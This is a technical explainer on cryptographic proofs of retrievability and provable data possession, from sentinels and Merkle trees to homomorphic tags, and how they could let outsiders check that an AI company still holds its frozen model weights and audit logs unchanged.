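# Checking that frozen model weights and audit logs are intact without reading them in full

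## What an audit of stored files has to show, and the tools it uses

Remote data checking is a branch of cryptography for checking files that one party stores and another depends on. The *prover* stores the file. The *verifier*, or auditor, keeps only a short key or fingerprint and questions the prover to learn whether the file is still there and unchanged, without reading it in full. The subject took its modern form in 2007, when Juels and Kaliski published definitions and protocols in *PORs*. Ateniese, Burns and colleagues separately published their own that year, in work they later expanded as *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*.

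Both groups had backup services and archives in mind. The same question now applies to AI companies' training data, logs of what a model did, and the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers that training produces. A saved copy of the weights is a *checkpoint*, and the weights in a checkpoint that its owner intends never to change again are called *frozen weights*. Suppose a company froze a checkpoint of one terabyte (10^12 bytes) two years ago and tells an outsider that it still has the file unchanged. The outsider cannot download a terabyte every week to check, and the company would be unlikely to hand over the weights anyway.

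### Six claims about a stored file

A company that calls a stored file "safe" may be making any of six claims, and evidence for one often does not support another.

| Claim | How it can fail unnoticed |
|---|---|
| The file is unaltered | Someone changes one number among billions; the name, size and date stay the same |
| The prover still holds it | The prover keeps a 32-byte fingerprint and deletes the file |
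| The verifier could recover all of it | Nearly every piece is intact, but the few missing ones make the file useless |
| It is the latest version | The prover shows last month's version, every piece of which is genuine |
| The log is complete | Every entry is intact, but nobody wrote down one of the events |
| No other copy exists | The official copy is intact and a second one sits on another machine |

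Ordinary integrity protection shows whether a file has been altered only when someone reads it. As Juels and Kaliski point out, a store can therefore change or delete a file without being detected until someone asks for it. This matters most for archives, where most files go unread for years and a loss may be past repair by the time somebody opens one. Ateniese and colleagues therefore have the verifier check at intervals. In their *provable data possession* (PDP) scheme, the prover shows that it holds a random sample of the file's fixed-size pieces, called *blocks*, and so very probably holds most of the file.

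Juels and Kaliski introduced a stronger notion, the *proof of retrievability* (PoR), in which the verifier must be able to rebuild the entire file from any prover that passes. The difference matters because a nearly complete file can be worthless. Ateniese and colleagues observe that one flipped bit may destroy an encrypted file. Juels and Kaliski say that a prover can still pass and then refuse to release the file, so their definition concerns what a verifier could extract from a snapshot of the prover's system.

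*Freshness* means that the data shown are the latest version. This is guaranteed for a frozen checkpoint, which has only one valid version. It is harder to check for files that are still being changed, because old blocks pass as genuine unless the verifier knows that a newer version exists. No check on stored bytes can show the *completeness* of a log, because a log can be intact even if some events were never recorded.

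The claim that no other copy of a file exists is the hardest to prove, because copying leaves no mark on the original. Something like a proof of deletion exists for small devices. The verifier cuts the device off from other machines and gives it a computation that needs every byte of its memory, which forces it to overwrite whatever was there. This works only if the verifier knows how much memory the device has and controls its connections, and no outsider can do both for a company that runs data centres and off-site backups. Evidence of *custody*, the continued holding of a file by a named party, therefore does not show whether anyone else holds it.

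### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common choice, gives 32 bytes whether the input is a word or a terabyte. Changing one bit of the input gives a very different output, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two inputs with the same output, a property called collision resistance. An outsider who recorded the checkpoint's hash two years ago can therefore hash the file today and check that it is the same.

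The noted hash acts as a *commitment*, a short value that fixes the file's content so that the company cannot later pass off a different file as the same one. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which proposes paying data suppliers by what their data add to a model, applies SHA-256 commitments to model parameters. Collision resistance makes the commitment binding. The trainer also mixes a random number into the input to make the commitment hiding, so that an observer cannot test guesses about the content. Without the random number, guessing a one-line log entry may be easy, though guessing a terabyte of weights is hopeless. The scheme also rounds weights to eight decimal places before hashing, because computers do not always reproduce the last digits of a calculation. Changes smaller than the rounding can leave the hash the same, so it is better to hash the stored bytes of a frozen file.

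A single hash is awkward for auditing because checking it requires reading the whole file. A *Merkle tree* avoids this by hashing in layers. The Linux kernel's *fs-verity* documentation describes a working example that protects read-only files. The software cuts a file into blocks, usually of 4,096 bytes, and hashes each one. It packs those hashes into new blocks of the same size, hashes these, and repeats until a single block remains. The hash of that block is the *root*. Each block holds 128 hashes, so each layer is about 128 times smaller than the one beneath it, and the tree adds about 1/127 to the size of a large file, or roughly 7.9 GB for the one-terabyte checkpoint.

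The textbook tree joins hashes in pairs, which makes it easier to see how one block is checked. Take a file of four blocks with hashes h1 to h4. The owner hashes h1 and h2 together into h12, then h3 and h4 into h34, and finally h12 and h34 into the root. To show that block 3 belongs to the file, the prover sends the block along with h4 and h12, which are called the *path* of block 3. The verifier hashes the block to get h3, hashes h3 with h4 to get h34, hashes h12 with h34, and compares the result with the root it kept. To pass off a false block, the prover would have to find a hash collision at one of these steps. *A Complexity-Theoretic Approach to Proofs of Space* (2026) states this property formally as position binding, meaning that no feasible attacker can open the same position of a committed file to two different values.

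Doubling the file adds one hash to the path. The checkpoint has between 2^27 and 2^28 blocks (244,140,625 blocks of 4,096 bytes), so a path has 28 hashes and takes up 896 bytes. The verifier permanently stores only the 32-byte root. fs-verity uses a wider tree, with four layers of hashes for the same file, but its proof for one block contains four whole hash blocks, or 16,384 bytes.

A hash tree's root alone does not uniquely identify a file. A small file whose content equals the top block of hashes of a large one has the same root, so fs-verity hashes the root together with the file's size. *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for checking model training done by a hired provider, hashes each piece together with its position. The parties keep the checkpoints and training data, and only the roots go onto a public blockchain.

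A root is also only as trustworthy as the way the verifier received it. If the verifier accepts any root that carries the company's signature, someone who can forge that signature can supply a false root. This is now a real concern. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026), in a joint statement with OpenAI, reported weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, but said that the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards institute, are unaffected. Three days earlier, in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) had inferred from a US government warning that 256-bit elliptic curves, which many signatures rely on, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought".

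Hash trees do not use elliptic curves, and Valsorda's summary of affected algorithms includes no hash function. In July, Aumasson (2026) judged in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* that AI-found attacks posed no threat to symmetric cryptography, which includes hash functions and ciphers such as AES. The new attack on AES reached seven of the cipher's ten rounds. This evidence concerns AES and applies to SHA-256 only by analogy. For now, it is prudent to re-sign old roots with a post-quantum scheme, though a verifier who recorded the root itself two years ago does not need a signature.

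### Erasure codes

A hash can reveal damage to a file but can't repair it. Repair requires redundant data, which an *erasure code* provides using less storage than full copies. Suppose the numbers 7 and 5 are stored with their sum, 12. If any one of the three is lost, it can be recovered from the other two, as in 12 − 5 = 7. Keeping a second copy of both numbers would mean storing four numbers instead of three, and would still guarantee recovery from only one loss, since both 7s might be lost.

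The sum helps only if the reader knows which number is wrong or missing. If the 7 silently turns into an 8, the sum no longer fits, but any of the three numbers could be the wrong one. Hashes or similar authenticators identify the bad block, so the reader can discard it and rebuild it as if it were missing. Ateniese and colleagues combine authenticators with Reed-Solomon codes, which expand k blocks into n and restore the originals from any k of them. *Proofs of Retrievability via Hardness Amplification* (Dodis, Vadhan and Wichs, 2009) describes a typical setting in which the coded file is a third larger than the original and any three quarters of its blocks (called *symbols* once coded) are enough to rebuild it, so a small amount of damage loses no data.

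### Reading everything, or reading a sample

In the simplest audit, the prover sends the whole file and both sides read all of it. Asking for the file's hash instead would save the verifier from reading the file, but a prover could keep the 32-byte hash, delete the terabyte file and still answer correctly, so each audit has to ask a new question. Juels and Kaliski describe an obvious fix. Before handing over the file, the verifier picks a secret key, computes a hash that depends on both the key and the file, and stores the result. At audit time it reveals the key, and the prover can produce the matching value only by running the entire file through the function. Each key works only once, so the verifier has to prepare and store a separate value for every audit it plans.

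The keyed hash covers every byte and the verifier reads almost nothing, but the prover has to read the whole file. From storage that delivers 5 GB per second, reading the checkpoint takes 200 seconds, which a company could do every night, while reading a training corpus of 100 petabytes takes about seven and a half months. Using more drives in parallel shortens the wait, but the prover still reads the same amount of data, and Ateniese and colleagues warn that audit reads compete with the store's ordinary traffic.

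In a *spot check*, the prover also reads only a little of the file. The verifier sends a *challenge*, a random choice of blocks, and the prover returns those blocks with their paths. For 460 blocks of the checkpoint, the prover reads 1.9 MB of the file and sends 2.3 MB, including the paths. Dodis and colleagues call the number of places the prover must read in one audit its *locality*, and try to keep it small regardless of file size.

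For a single terabyte, a full read is practical and gives better evidence, so sampling is mostly a convenience. Sampling becomes worthwhile when the collection is too large to read, the storage is slow, or audits run every hour. This simple form of sampling has a drawback for secret weights because it reveals the sampled blocks to the verifier, while the keyed hash reveals nothing about the file.

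### What a sample of blocks catches

Let a fraction f of the blocks be bad, meaning missing or altered by even one bit. A block drawn at random is good with probability 1 − f. If the verifier draws k blocks, all of them are good with probability (1 − f)^k, and the damage then goes unnoticed. The chance of catching it is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1% of the blocks are bad, the chance that 460 random draws all miss them is (0.99)^460, or about 0.0098, so the audit catches the damage with a probability just above 99%. This formula assumes that the verifier can draw the same block twice. Drawing distinct blocks does slightly better, because each good block drawn raises the share of bad blocks among the rest. Ateniese and colleagues, who gave the 460-block example, bound the exact probability of detection between 99.0% and 99.2% for their file of 10,000 blocks. At 244 million blocks, the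 correction is negligible.

The size of the file does not enter the formula, so 460 draws detect the loss of 10 GB from the checkpoint as reliably as the loss of a petabyte from the 100-petabyte corpus. Detecting damage to a smaller fraction of the file takes more draws. For 99% detection, k is about 4.6/f, so the verifier needs about 4,600 blocks to detect damage to 0.1% of the file and 46,000 to detect damage to 0.01%.

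Such an audit would almost certainly miss a single bad block in the checkpoint. The 460 draws include it with probability 460/244,140,625, or about twice in a million audits. Daily audits for a year would find it with a probability of about 0.07%. To have a 99% chance of finding it in one audit, the verifier would have to draw 99% of the file.

These figures hold wherever the prover puts the damage, as long as it cannot predict which positions will be checked. A prover who knew the 460 positions in advance could keep only the 1.9 MB stored there, along with the paths, and discard the rest.

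### Who might cheat

A careless storage provider loses data through a failed disk or a botched migration and doesn't report it. Dodis and colleagues describe a provider that reasons the client will probably never open the file, and so will never find out. Ateniese and colleagues add that the provider may want to protect its reputation. A spot check finds the loss of a whole drive at once but will almost certainly miss the loss of a few blocks.

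Sampling works best against a storage provider that deletes data to save money, because the provider gains only by deleting a lot, whether to sell the same space twice or to avoid the cost of keeping rarely read files. If it deletes even 1% of the checkpoint, the next audit has a 99% chance of catching it. Juels and Kaliski also consider a provider that moves files to slower, cheaper equipment. For such purely economic cheating, they define a weaker attacker that answers a challenge either correctly or not at all.

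An insider who changes a handful of weights, or one line in a log, may alter a single block, and the audit of 460 blocks would then detect the change only about twice in a million times. To guard against this, the verifier needs to read the whole file, check each block when it is used, as fs-verity does, or use a coded file from which it can restore the original.

An operator who controls both a log and the hash tree over it can change an old entry, recompute every hash above it, and present a new root. Every block will then match that root, even in a full read. An outsider can detect the change only by holding a root from before it. In an append-only log such as Certificate Transparency, the public record of website certificates, a short proof shows whether the new root extends the old one with every earlier entry unchanged and in place.

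## Hidden check blocks in an archived file: Juels and Kaliski, 2007

Juels and Kaliski reject a keyed hash of the whole file because it requires a stored value for every planned audit and a full read by the prover each time. Random spot checks use far fewer resources, but they almost always miss damage to a few blocks. Juels and Kaliski therefore hide check blocks, which they call *sentinels*, in the file to reveal large losses, and use an error-correcting code to repair small ones. The verifier keeps one secret key for all its files and a counter of a few dozen bits for each file.

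### Preparing the file

The verifier prepares the file in four steps before handing it over. The paper's worked example uses a 2 GB file of 134,217,728 blocks, each 16 bytes long.

1. The verifier divides the blocks into chunks of 223 and uses a Reed-Solomon code to add 32 blocks to each chunk, which makes 255. The code can restore a chunk in which up to 16 blocks are wrong. It could restore 32 if the verifier knew which blocks were wrong, but here the decoding has to locate them as well.
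2. It encrypts every block separately, so that it can still decrypt the remaining blocks if the archive loses some.
3. It creates a million sentinels of 16 bytes each and adds them to the end of the file. To make sentinel number 5, for example, it feeds its secret key and the number 5 into a one-way function, which is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse.
4. It shuffles all the blocks, including the sentinels, into an order that depends on the key. Anyone with the key can calculate where a given block has gone, so the verifier needs no list of positions.

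The archive receives 154,477,870 blocks, 15% more than the original file had. Nearly all of the increase comes from the error-correcting code, and sentinels make up less than 1% of the stored blocks. For a typical file, Juels and Kaliski expect about the same total expansion, with sentinels taking up about 2%.

### Auditing with sentinels

To run an audit, the verifier calculates the positions of the next 1,000 unused sentinels and sends them to the archive, which returns the blocks it holds there. The verifier then regenerates the sentinels from its key and compares them with the returned blocks. A thousand sentinels take up 16 KB, but the archive can reduce its answer to 32 bytes by sending two bitwise sums (exclusive-or), one over all the sentinels and one over a random subset that the verifier picks. A verifier who needs the file back can work out the individual blocks by repeating a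 challenge with different subsets.

The archive cannot distinguish sentinels from data because both look like random bytes without the key, and the shuffle hides where the sentinels are. If it deletes 1% of the file, it will destroy about 1% of the sentinels as well, even if it tries to keep them all.

The sentinels contain no information about the file, so an archive that could recognise them could keep those 16 MB, delete the 2 GB of data and pass every audit. The security of the scheme therefore depends on keeping their positions secret, but each audit reveals 1,000 of them. The archive could then keep those blocks and delete others, so the verifier can use each sentinel only once. A million sentinels last for 1,000 audits, or a little under three years at one a day.

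Juels and Kaliski considered reusing sentinels through *private information retrieval*, which lets a client fetch an item from a server without revealing which one. The archive would then never learn where the sentinels are. However, the server has to process the whole file for each request, as it does with the keyed hash. Putting a tag on each block or group of blocks also removes the limit on the number of audits.

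### Small, large and middling damage

The error-correcting code repairs damage too small for the sentinels to detect reliably. In one of the paper's examples, the archive flips three random bits. A single audit in the worked configuration has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of detecting this, but the code can repair the damage even if all three bits fall in the same chunk.

If the archive corrupts 20% of the blocks, the average chunk has about 51 wrong blocks, far more than the 16 that the code can correct, and the file is lost. But each sentinel the verifier requests has a one-in-five chance of being corrupted, so the chance that 100 sentinels all come back intact is 0.8^100, or about two in ten billion.

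The difficult cases lie in between, where the damage might be enough to destroy the file but small enough to escape notice. Juels and Kaliski calculate that if the archive has corrupted 0.5% of the blocks, the chance that the file is beyond repair is less than 1 in 200,000. An audit of 1,000 sentinels detects this damage with a probability of at least 71.3%, and the chance that twelve audits all miss it is less than one in a million.

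The 71.3% figure is low because it covers an unreliable archive as well as one that has deleted data. A block counts as corrupted if the archive returns it correctly less than three quarters of the time, so a corrupted sentinel may still pass in any one audit. If the archive has deleted 0.5% of the blocks, the ordinary sampling formula applies and a single audit has a 99.3% chance of detecting the loss.

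### The general argument and the layout of the code

The same reasoning works for any code. Suppose the verifier can rebuild the file from any fraction r of its coded blocks. If the file is beyond repair, the prover must hold less than that fraction, so a randomly chosen block is intact with probability below r. An audit of k independently chosen blocks therefore misses the loss with probability at most about r^k.

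More redundancy lowers r, which reduces the number of samples needed. The table assumes an ideal code over the whole file, for which r is the original size divided by the coded size.

| Extra storage for the code | Fraction r needed to rebuild | Samples for a 99% chance of detecting unrecoverable loss | Samples to miss it less than once in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.990 | 463 | 1,389 |
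| 10% | 0.909 | 49 | 145 |
| 33% | 0.750 | 17 | 49 |
| 100% | 0.500 | 7 | 20 |

If a file has no error-correcting code, losing one block ruins it, and a small sample will almost never find the loss. The code can repair a loss that small, so the verifier only has to find losses too large to repair, and a few dozen samples are enough for that.

The argument assumes that the location of the missing blocks doesn't matter. That holds for a single code spanning the whole file, but Juels and Kaliski considered such codes hard to run on large files, so they cut theirs into 601,874 chunks. As a result, seventeen wrong blocks in one chunk are enough to destroy part of the file. An archive operator who knew which blocks belonged together could delete a whole chunk without touching any sentinels, so no audit would detect it.

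Because the file is encrypted and shuffled, the archive can't see the chunks and can only spread its damage over them at random. At 0.5% damage, the average chunk has about 1.3 wrong blocks, and it is extremely unlikely that any of the 600,000 chunks has more than 16, the most a chunk can survive. At 1% damage, the paper's formula limits the chance of an unrecoverable file only to about 9%. So although each chunk can survive errors in 6% of its blocks, the guarantee for the whole file holds at an r of about 0.995. The guarantee is also probabilistic, whereas a single code over the whole file would give certainty.

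### Defining retrievability

An archive may store a file in any form, for example compressed or split over many machines, so a definition of "having the file" can't refer to particular bytes on a disk. Juels and Kaliski instead define it by whether an *extractor* can recover the file. The extractor is an algorithm that has the verifier's keys, sends the archive as many challenges as it needs and rebuilds the file from the answers. A scheme is a proof of retrievability if the extractor succeeds with any archive that passes audits often enough.

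The parameter λ is the pass rate that counts as "often enough", and ρ is an upper limit on the chance that a cheating prover can pass at that rate while the extractor still fails. In the worked example, λ is about 29% and ρ is less than 1 in 200,000, so a prover that passes even three audits in ten almost certainly holds a recoverable file.

In the sentinel scheme, the extractor requests every block, undoes the shuffle, discards the sentinels, decrypts the rest and corrects the errors. If the archive answers unreliably, the extractor requests each block many times and takes the majority answer. With 1,800 requests per block, the chance that this vote fails is below 2^-80.

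Extraction takes far more requests than an audit, so a real archive could notice the difference and stop cooperating. The definition rules this out by treating the prover as a snapshot that the extractor can reset after each answer. Juels and Kaliski compare this to having a memory dump or backup tape of the server. They argue that any definition needs some restriction of this kind, because an archive that recognises an attempt to retrieve the file can always refuse.

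Their proof also needs a more questionable assumption, called *block isolation*. Whether the prover returns one block correctly must be independent of whether it returns the others correctly. This excludes a prover that answers an entire challenge correctly 40% of the time and sends garbage otherwise. Such a prover would pass 40% of its audits, well above λ, but the majority vote would almost always fail to recover the file.

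### The earlier definition by Naor and Rothblum

Naor and Rothblum had defined a similar object, the *sublinear authenticator*, two years earlier in *The Complexity of Online Memory Checking*. It consists of three algorithms. An encoder turns the file into a long public version, which goes into unreliable storage, and a short secret that the user keeps. A verifier reads a few places in the public version and accepts or rejects it. A decoder tries to recover the original file. If an attacker has altered the public version so much that the decoder fails, the verifier must reject it with at least 90% probability.

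One of their constructions uses a code that doubles the file's size and can repair errors in up to a twentieth of its positions. The verifier checks 60 random positions. If the file is beyond repair, at least one position in twenty is wrong, so the probability that all 60 checks miss the errors is at most (19/20)^60, or just under 5%. This is the r^k argument with r = 0.95.

Naor and Rothblum also proved that for such a check to work against an attacker with unlimited computing power, the length of the secret multiplied by the number of bits read per check must be at least proportional to the length of the file. Getting much below this bound requires one-way functions, so a verifier like Juels and Kaliski's, which audits a huge file with a short key and a small sample, depends on cryptography.

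The two definitions differ in what they allow the attacker to do. Naor and Rothblum let the attacker change the stored file in any way, but the altered version is fixed before the check begins, and the verifier reads it directly. Juels and Kaliski let the prover answer the same question differently each time. Their definition also covers answers that combine several blocks, such as sums of sentinels. *Compact Proofs of Retrievability* (Shacham and Waters, 2013) adopted their definition for schemes that use tags and proved those schemes secure against arbitrary provers.

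Juels and Kaliski's proof for the sentinel scheme falls short of their own definition, as Dodis and colleagues show. The proof assumes block isolation, which more or less restricts the prover to holding one altered file and answering from it honestly, a case Naor and Rothblum had already covered. The definition was stronger than the earlier one, but the proof did not establish that added strength.

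### Shorter audits and a full proof

Bowers, Juels and Oprea, in *Proofs of Retrievability*, removed the block isolation assumption by adding a second, inner code. The original, outer code still protects the stored file. For each challenge, the prover applies the inner code to the blocks the verifier selected and sends back one symbol of the result. The inner code takes up no storage because the prover computes it on demand. To recover the file, the verifier requests all the symbols for the same selection of blocks. It can then reconstruct those blocks even if some of the answers are false, and the outer code repairs the errors that remain.

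With about 14% extra storage, one version of this scheme needs 20 challenges where the original needs 400 for the same level of security. Alternatively, the verifier can halve the redundancy of the outer code and still need fewer than 100 challenges. The scheme also tolerates an error rate at least ten times higher than the original does. However, recovering a file from a misbehaving archive takes more work, and the prover has to read and combine many blocks for each answer.

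In tests by Bowers and colleagues, a Java program prepared files at about 3 MB per second on a 2.16 GHz processor, with the outer code taking most of the time. At that speed, a one-terabyte checkpoint would take almost four days. They expected an optimised C program to make the coding several times faster. Their design leaves the original file unencrypted and in its normal order, and the verifier encrypts and shuffles only the redundant blocks, so a user can read the file from an honest archive without decoding anything.

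The scheme's security still depends on the prover answering fewer than half of the possible challenges wrongly during recovery. The exact limit depends on the two codes. Audits can show that the prover has stayed within this limit so far, but Juels and Kaliski have to assume that it continues to do so while the verifier rebuilds the file.

Dodis and colleagues gave the first proof for a scheme of this type that makes no simplifying assumption about how the prover behaves. The r^k argument shows only that a prover that has lost too many blocks will fail. A proof must show that the file can be recovered from any prover that passes with a probability above r^k, even if its answers do not match any single stored file.

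They solved this with a *direct product theorem* from complexity theory. Roughly, if nobody can do a task with probability above r, then nobody can do k independent copies of it at once with probability much above r^k. Here the task is to give the correct block at a random position. A prover that gets k positions right more often than r^k can therefore be turned into a procedure that gets a fraction r of single positions right, and the code can rebuild the file from those. If the prover's answers fit several possible files, the procedure produces a short list, and the verifier picks the right one using a short secret hash of the original.

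Their scheme also needs much less storage when the number of audits is limited. The verifier computes the answers to all future challenges in advance and stores an encrypted-looking checksum of each answer with the prover. This takes 32 bytes per audit, compared with 16 KB for 1,000 sentinels. They calculate that for a 1 GB file, tags that allow unlimited audits would save storage only after 33 million audits, or about 3,800 years at one an hour. A limit on the number of audits is therefore a minor drawback for a frozen file.

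### Limits of a passed audit

Dodis and colleagues point out that when audits are much shorter than the file, no protocol can stop a prover from passing them all and then withholding the file. The owner needs a contract or a court to deal with such a refusal.

The audit detects loss but doesn't prevent it. The code repairs a small amount of damage, but a fire at the archive could destroy all the coded blocks together. Juels and Kaliski suggest that the owner spread the file over several providers, audit each one, and move data away from any that fail. The archive could still keep every block on one drive and pass, since the sentinels don't show where blocks are stored.

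The scheme is meant for owners who have no other copy of the file, and for outside auditors who should not see its contents. It is of little use to a verifier who has kept a copy, because they can request random blocks and compare them. The sentinels are random values, so an audit reveals nothing about the file. The owner can give an auditor the keys for checking the sentinels and keep the key for decrypting the data. Juels and Kaliski give the example of a lawyer who checks that the other side in a case has archived a set of documents, without yet being able to read them.

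This arrangement requires the archive and the party that prepares the file to be separate. An AI company that stores its own weights and inserts its own sentinels would know where the sentinels are, so it could delete the weights and still pass every audit. An outsider would have to encode the file and keep the key. The company could encrypt the weights first so that the outsider never saw them, but the outsider would still have to process the whole terabyte once.

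## Short answers from tagged blocks: provable data possession and compact proofs

Unlike a sentinel, which works for only one audit, a *tag* can be reused for as long as the file exists. A tag is a short authenticator stored beside a block, and only the holder of a secret key can create one. If every block has a tag, the verifier can request any blocks as often as it likes and doesn't need to keep any positions secret.

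The simplest tag is a keyed hash of the block and its position. In an audit, the prover returns the requested blocks with their tags, and the verifier recomputes each tag. This works, but the answer is long, at 1.9 MB for 460 blocks of the one-terabyte checkpoint. Ateniese and colleagues shortened it by using *homomorphic* tags, which let anyone compute the tag of two blocks' sum from the tags of the two blocks. The prover can add the 460 blocks into one value and the 460 tags into another, and the verifier can check that the two totals match without receiving the blocks themselves.

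### Possession as a game

Ateniese and colleagues define a PDP scheme by four algorithms.

1. *KeyGen*: the client, who owns the file, generates a public key and a secret key.
2. *TagBlock*: the client computes a tag for each block. It sends the file and the tags to the server and may then delete its own copies.
3. *GenProof*: the server computes a proof from the challenge, the blocks and the tags.
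4. *CheckProof*: the client checks the proof against the challenge, using its keys, and outputs "success" or "failure".

Security is defined by a game between a challenger, who plays the client, and an attacker, who plays the server. The challenger generates the keys and gives the attacker the public one. The attacker chooses the file's blocks one at a time and receives a tag for each, so its later choices can depend on earlier tags. The challenger then names some of the blocks, and the attacker wins if it produces a proof that CheckProof accepts.

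A scheme guarantees possession if an attacker's chance of winning is practically the same as the chance that an extractor can recover the challenged blocks by questioning the attacker repeatedly. An attacker who wins must therefore hold those blocks in some form, possibly compressed. The game covers only the challenged blocks, so any conclusion about the rest of the file comes from random sampling.

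Their main scheme, S-PDP, uses RSA arithmetic, in which all calculations are modulo a large number N whose factors are secret. The tag of block b at position i is

T = (h(i) · g^b)^d mod N

Here d is the secret exponent, g is a public number, and h(i) is a hash of the block's position i and a secret value. The hash stops the server from using one block's tag for another. Multiplying powers of g adds their exponents, so the product of several tags is a tag for the sum of their blocks.

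For a 4 GB file of a million blocks, the tags take 128 MB and the client keeps about 3 KB. The challenge is 168 bytes and the answer is 148 bytes, though the answer covers 460 blocks of 4 KB. The answer is so short because the server sends a hash of a power of g instead of the sum of the blocks. The security proof therefore needs a "knowledge of exponent" assumption, roughly that anyone who produces a certain pair of numbers must know the exponent that links them. Shacham and Waters call such assumptions strong and nonstandard. Ateniese and colleagues also describe a variant that sends the sum itself and avoids the assumption, but its answer is slightly longer than a block.

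### The secret-key scheme of Shacham and Waters

Shacham and Waters replaced RSA with ordinary arithmetic modulo a prime p. The verifier first expands the file with an erasure code and treats each block as a number m_i smaller than p. It picks a secret number α and a secret key k for a pseudorandom function f, which turns a block's position into a number that nobody can predict without the key. The tag of block i is

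σ_i = f_k(i) + α · m_i (mod p)

The prover stores the blocks and the tags. For an audit, the verifier picks a random set of positions and a random coefficient ν_i for each. The prover multiplies every requested block by its coefficient and adds the results, then does the same with the tags:

μ = Σ ν_i · m_i (mod p)

σ = Σ ν_i · σ_i (mod p)

It sends back μ and σ, and the verifier checks whether

σ = α · μ + Σ ν_i · f_k(i) (mod p)

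The two sides are equal for an honest prover because σ is a weighted sum of terms f_k(i) + α · m_i. The verifier knows α, the key, the positions and the coefficients, so it can calculate the right-hand side without the blocks.

### The scheme in small numbers

Take p = 101 and α = 17, and a file of four blocks.

| Position i | Block m_i | f_k(i) | Tag σ_i = f_k(i) + 17 · m_i (mod 101) |
|---|---|---|---|
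| 1 | 12 | 23 | 25 |
| 2 | 45 | 64 | 21 |
| 3 | 8 | 5 | 40 |
| 4 | 30 | 88 | 93 |

The verifier challenges blocks 2 and 4 with the coefficients 3 and 10. An honest prover computes μ = 3 · 45 + 10 · 30 = 435, which is 31 modulo 101, and σ = 3 · 21 + 10 · 93 = 993, which is 84 modulo 101. The verifier regenerates f_k(2) = 64 and f_k(4) = 88 from its key and computes 17 · 31 + 3 · 64 + 10 · 88 = 1,599. This is also 84 modulo 101, so the prover passes.

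Suppose the prover has changed block 4 from 30 to 31 and kept the old tag. The prover's μ becomes 445, or 41 modulo 101, while σ stays at 84. The verifier computes 17 · 41 + 3 · 64 + 10 · 88 = 1,769, which is 52 modulo 101. Since 52 is not 84, the audit fails.

To hide the change, the prover would have to adjust σ by α times the error in μ, and it does not know α. A guess succeeds about once in a hundred attempts with p = 101, and about once in 2^128 with a 128-bit prime. The prover can't work out α from the tags because each one contains a different unknown f_k(i). Without that term, the tag of block 1 would be 17 · 12, and dividing by 12 would reveal α. Using the same f_k(i) for two different blocks would also reveal α by subtraction, which makes tags awkward for files that change.

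Anyone who knows the secrets can pass the check without the file. They can set μ to 0 and σ to 3 · 64 + 10 · 88, which is 62 modulo 101, and the equation holds. An AI company that tagged its own weights could therefore delete them and keep passing the check, just as it could with sentinels it made itself.

### Why the coefficients have to be random

If every coefficient were 1, a prover that added 5 to block 2 and subtracted 5 from block 4 would still report the correct sum, 75, for any challenge that included both blocks. With the coefficients 3 and 10, its μ is 97 instead of 31, so it fails the check.

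Random coefficients also let the verifier recover single blocks from combined answers. If it challenges blocks 2 and 4 again with the coefficients 5 and 2, it gets μ = 83. It now has two equations in two unknowns, and solving them gives 45 and 30. Shacham and Waters build their extractor on this algebra, and an auditor who issued enough challenges could use it to read the file.

Ateniese and colleagues offer E-PDP, a faster version of their own scheme that sets every coefficient to 1. They state that it proves possession only of the sum of the requested blocks. They considered a server that stores every possible sum in advance, and calculated that with 1,000 blocks and 101 per challenge it would need about 10^140 values. Shacham and Waters found an attack on a very similar scheme in which the cheating server stores no more than an honest one and passes almost 9% of audits.

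Ateniese and colleagues reply that the attack does not carry over directly if each challenge has an odd number of blocks, because it would then require a number that RSA keeps secret. They accept that other attacks might exist. A server that passes 9% of its audits has a more than 90% chance of failing the first one, so the attack is a poor way to cheat a regular auditor. It still breaks the guarantee that a prover who sometimes passes must hold the file.

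### Length of the tags and the answer

In the scheme above, each tag is as long as its block, so the tags double the storage. Shacham and Waters reduce this overhead by putting s numbers in each block and computing one tag per block, using a separate secret multiplier for each of the s numbers. The tags then take up only 1/s as much space as the data, but the prover has to return s combined values and one combined tag.

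For the checkpoint, with 4,096-byte blocks and 16-byte numbers, s is 256 and the tags take up 3.9 GB. The answer is 4,112 bytes however many blocks the verifier samples, compared with 2.3 MB for 460 blocks with their hash paths. The prover still has to read all the sampled blocks. With s = 1, Shacham and Waters get the answer down to 20 bytes at 80-bit security, which is now considered too low. At the 128 bits usual today, the same rule gives 32 bytes. Xu and Chang (2012) avoid the trade-off between storage and answer length. Their tags also add 1/s to storage, but each check takes only 920 bits of communication. Their scheme requires an additional assumption about a problem related to discrete logarithms.

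The challenge is longer than the shortest answers because it lists a position and a coefficient for every sampled block. At 80-bit security, with 80 sampled blocks of the checkpoint, it takes about 1 KB. The verifier could send a short seed and let the prover generate the list, but the known proof for this shortcut relies on the random oracle model, which treats a hash function as if it were perfectly random. Dodis and colleagues later showed how to shorten the challenge without that assumption.

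The verifier needs to store only two keys for any number of files. It encrypts and authenticates the secrets for each file and leaves them with the prover, who returns them at the start of every audit. The verifier doesn't have to keep a counter up to date, as it does with sentinels, so several verifiers can audit the same file without coordinating.

### Letting anyone check

In the secret-key scheme, the same key makes tags and checks answers. If an auditor leaks it to the prover, later audits are worthless. The auditor also can't prove a failure to a third party, because anyone with the key could fabricate the whole exchange.

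Shacham and Waters solve this with a second scheme, in which the owner makes the tags with a private key and anyone with the public key can check them. Each tag is a BLS signature, a digital signature that is a point on an elliptic curve. To tag a block, the owner hashes its position to a point, adds a public point multiplied by the block's value, and multiplies the result by the private key. The prover combines blocks and tags with random coefficients as before.

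The verifier can compute the combined tag except for the last step, multiplication by the private key, which it doesn't have. It therefore checks the tag with a *pairing*, a function of two curve points in which multiplying either point by a number has the same effect on the result. The public key is a fixed base point multiplied by the private key, so pairing the combined tag with the base point must give the same value as pairing the verifier's unfinished result with the public key. Because this check doesn't need the private key, a regulator, customer or journalist can run the audit, a property called *public verifiability*.

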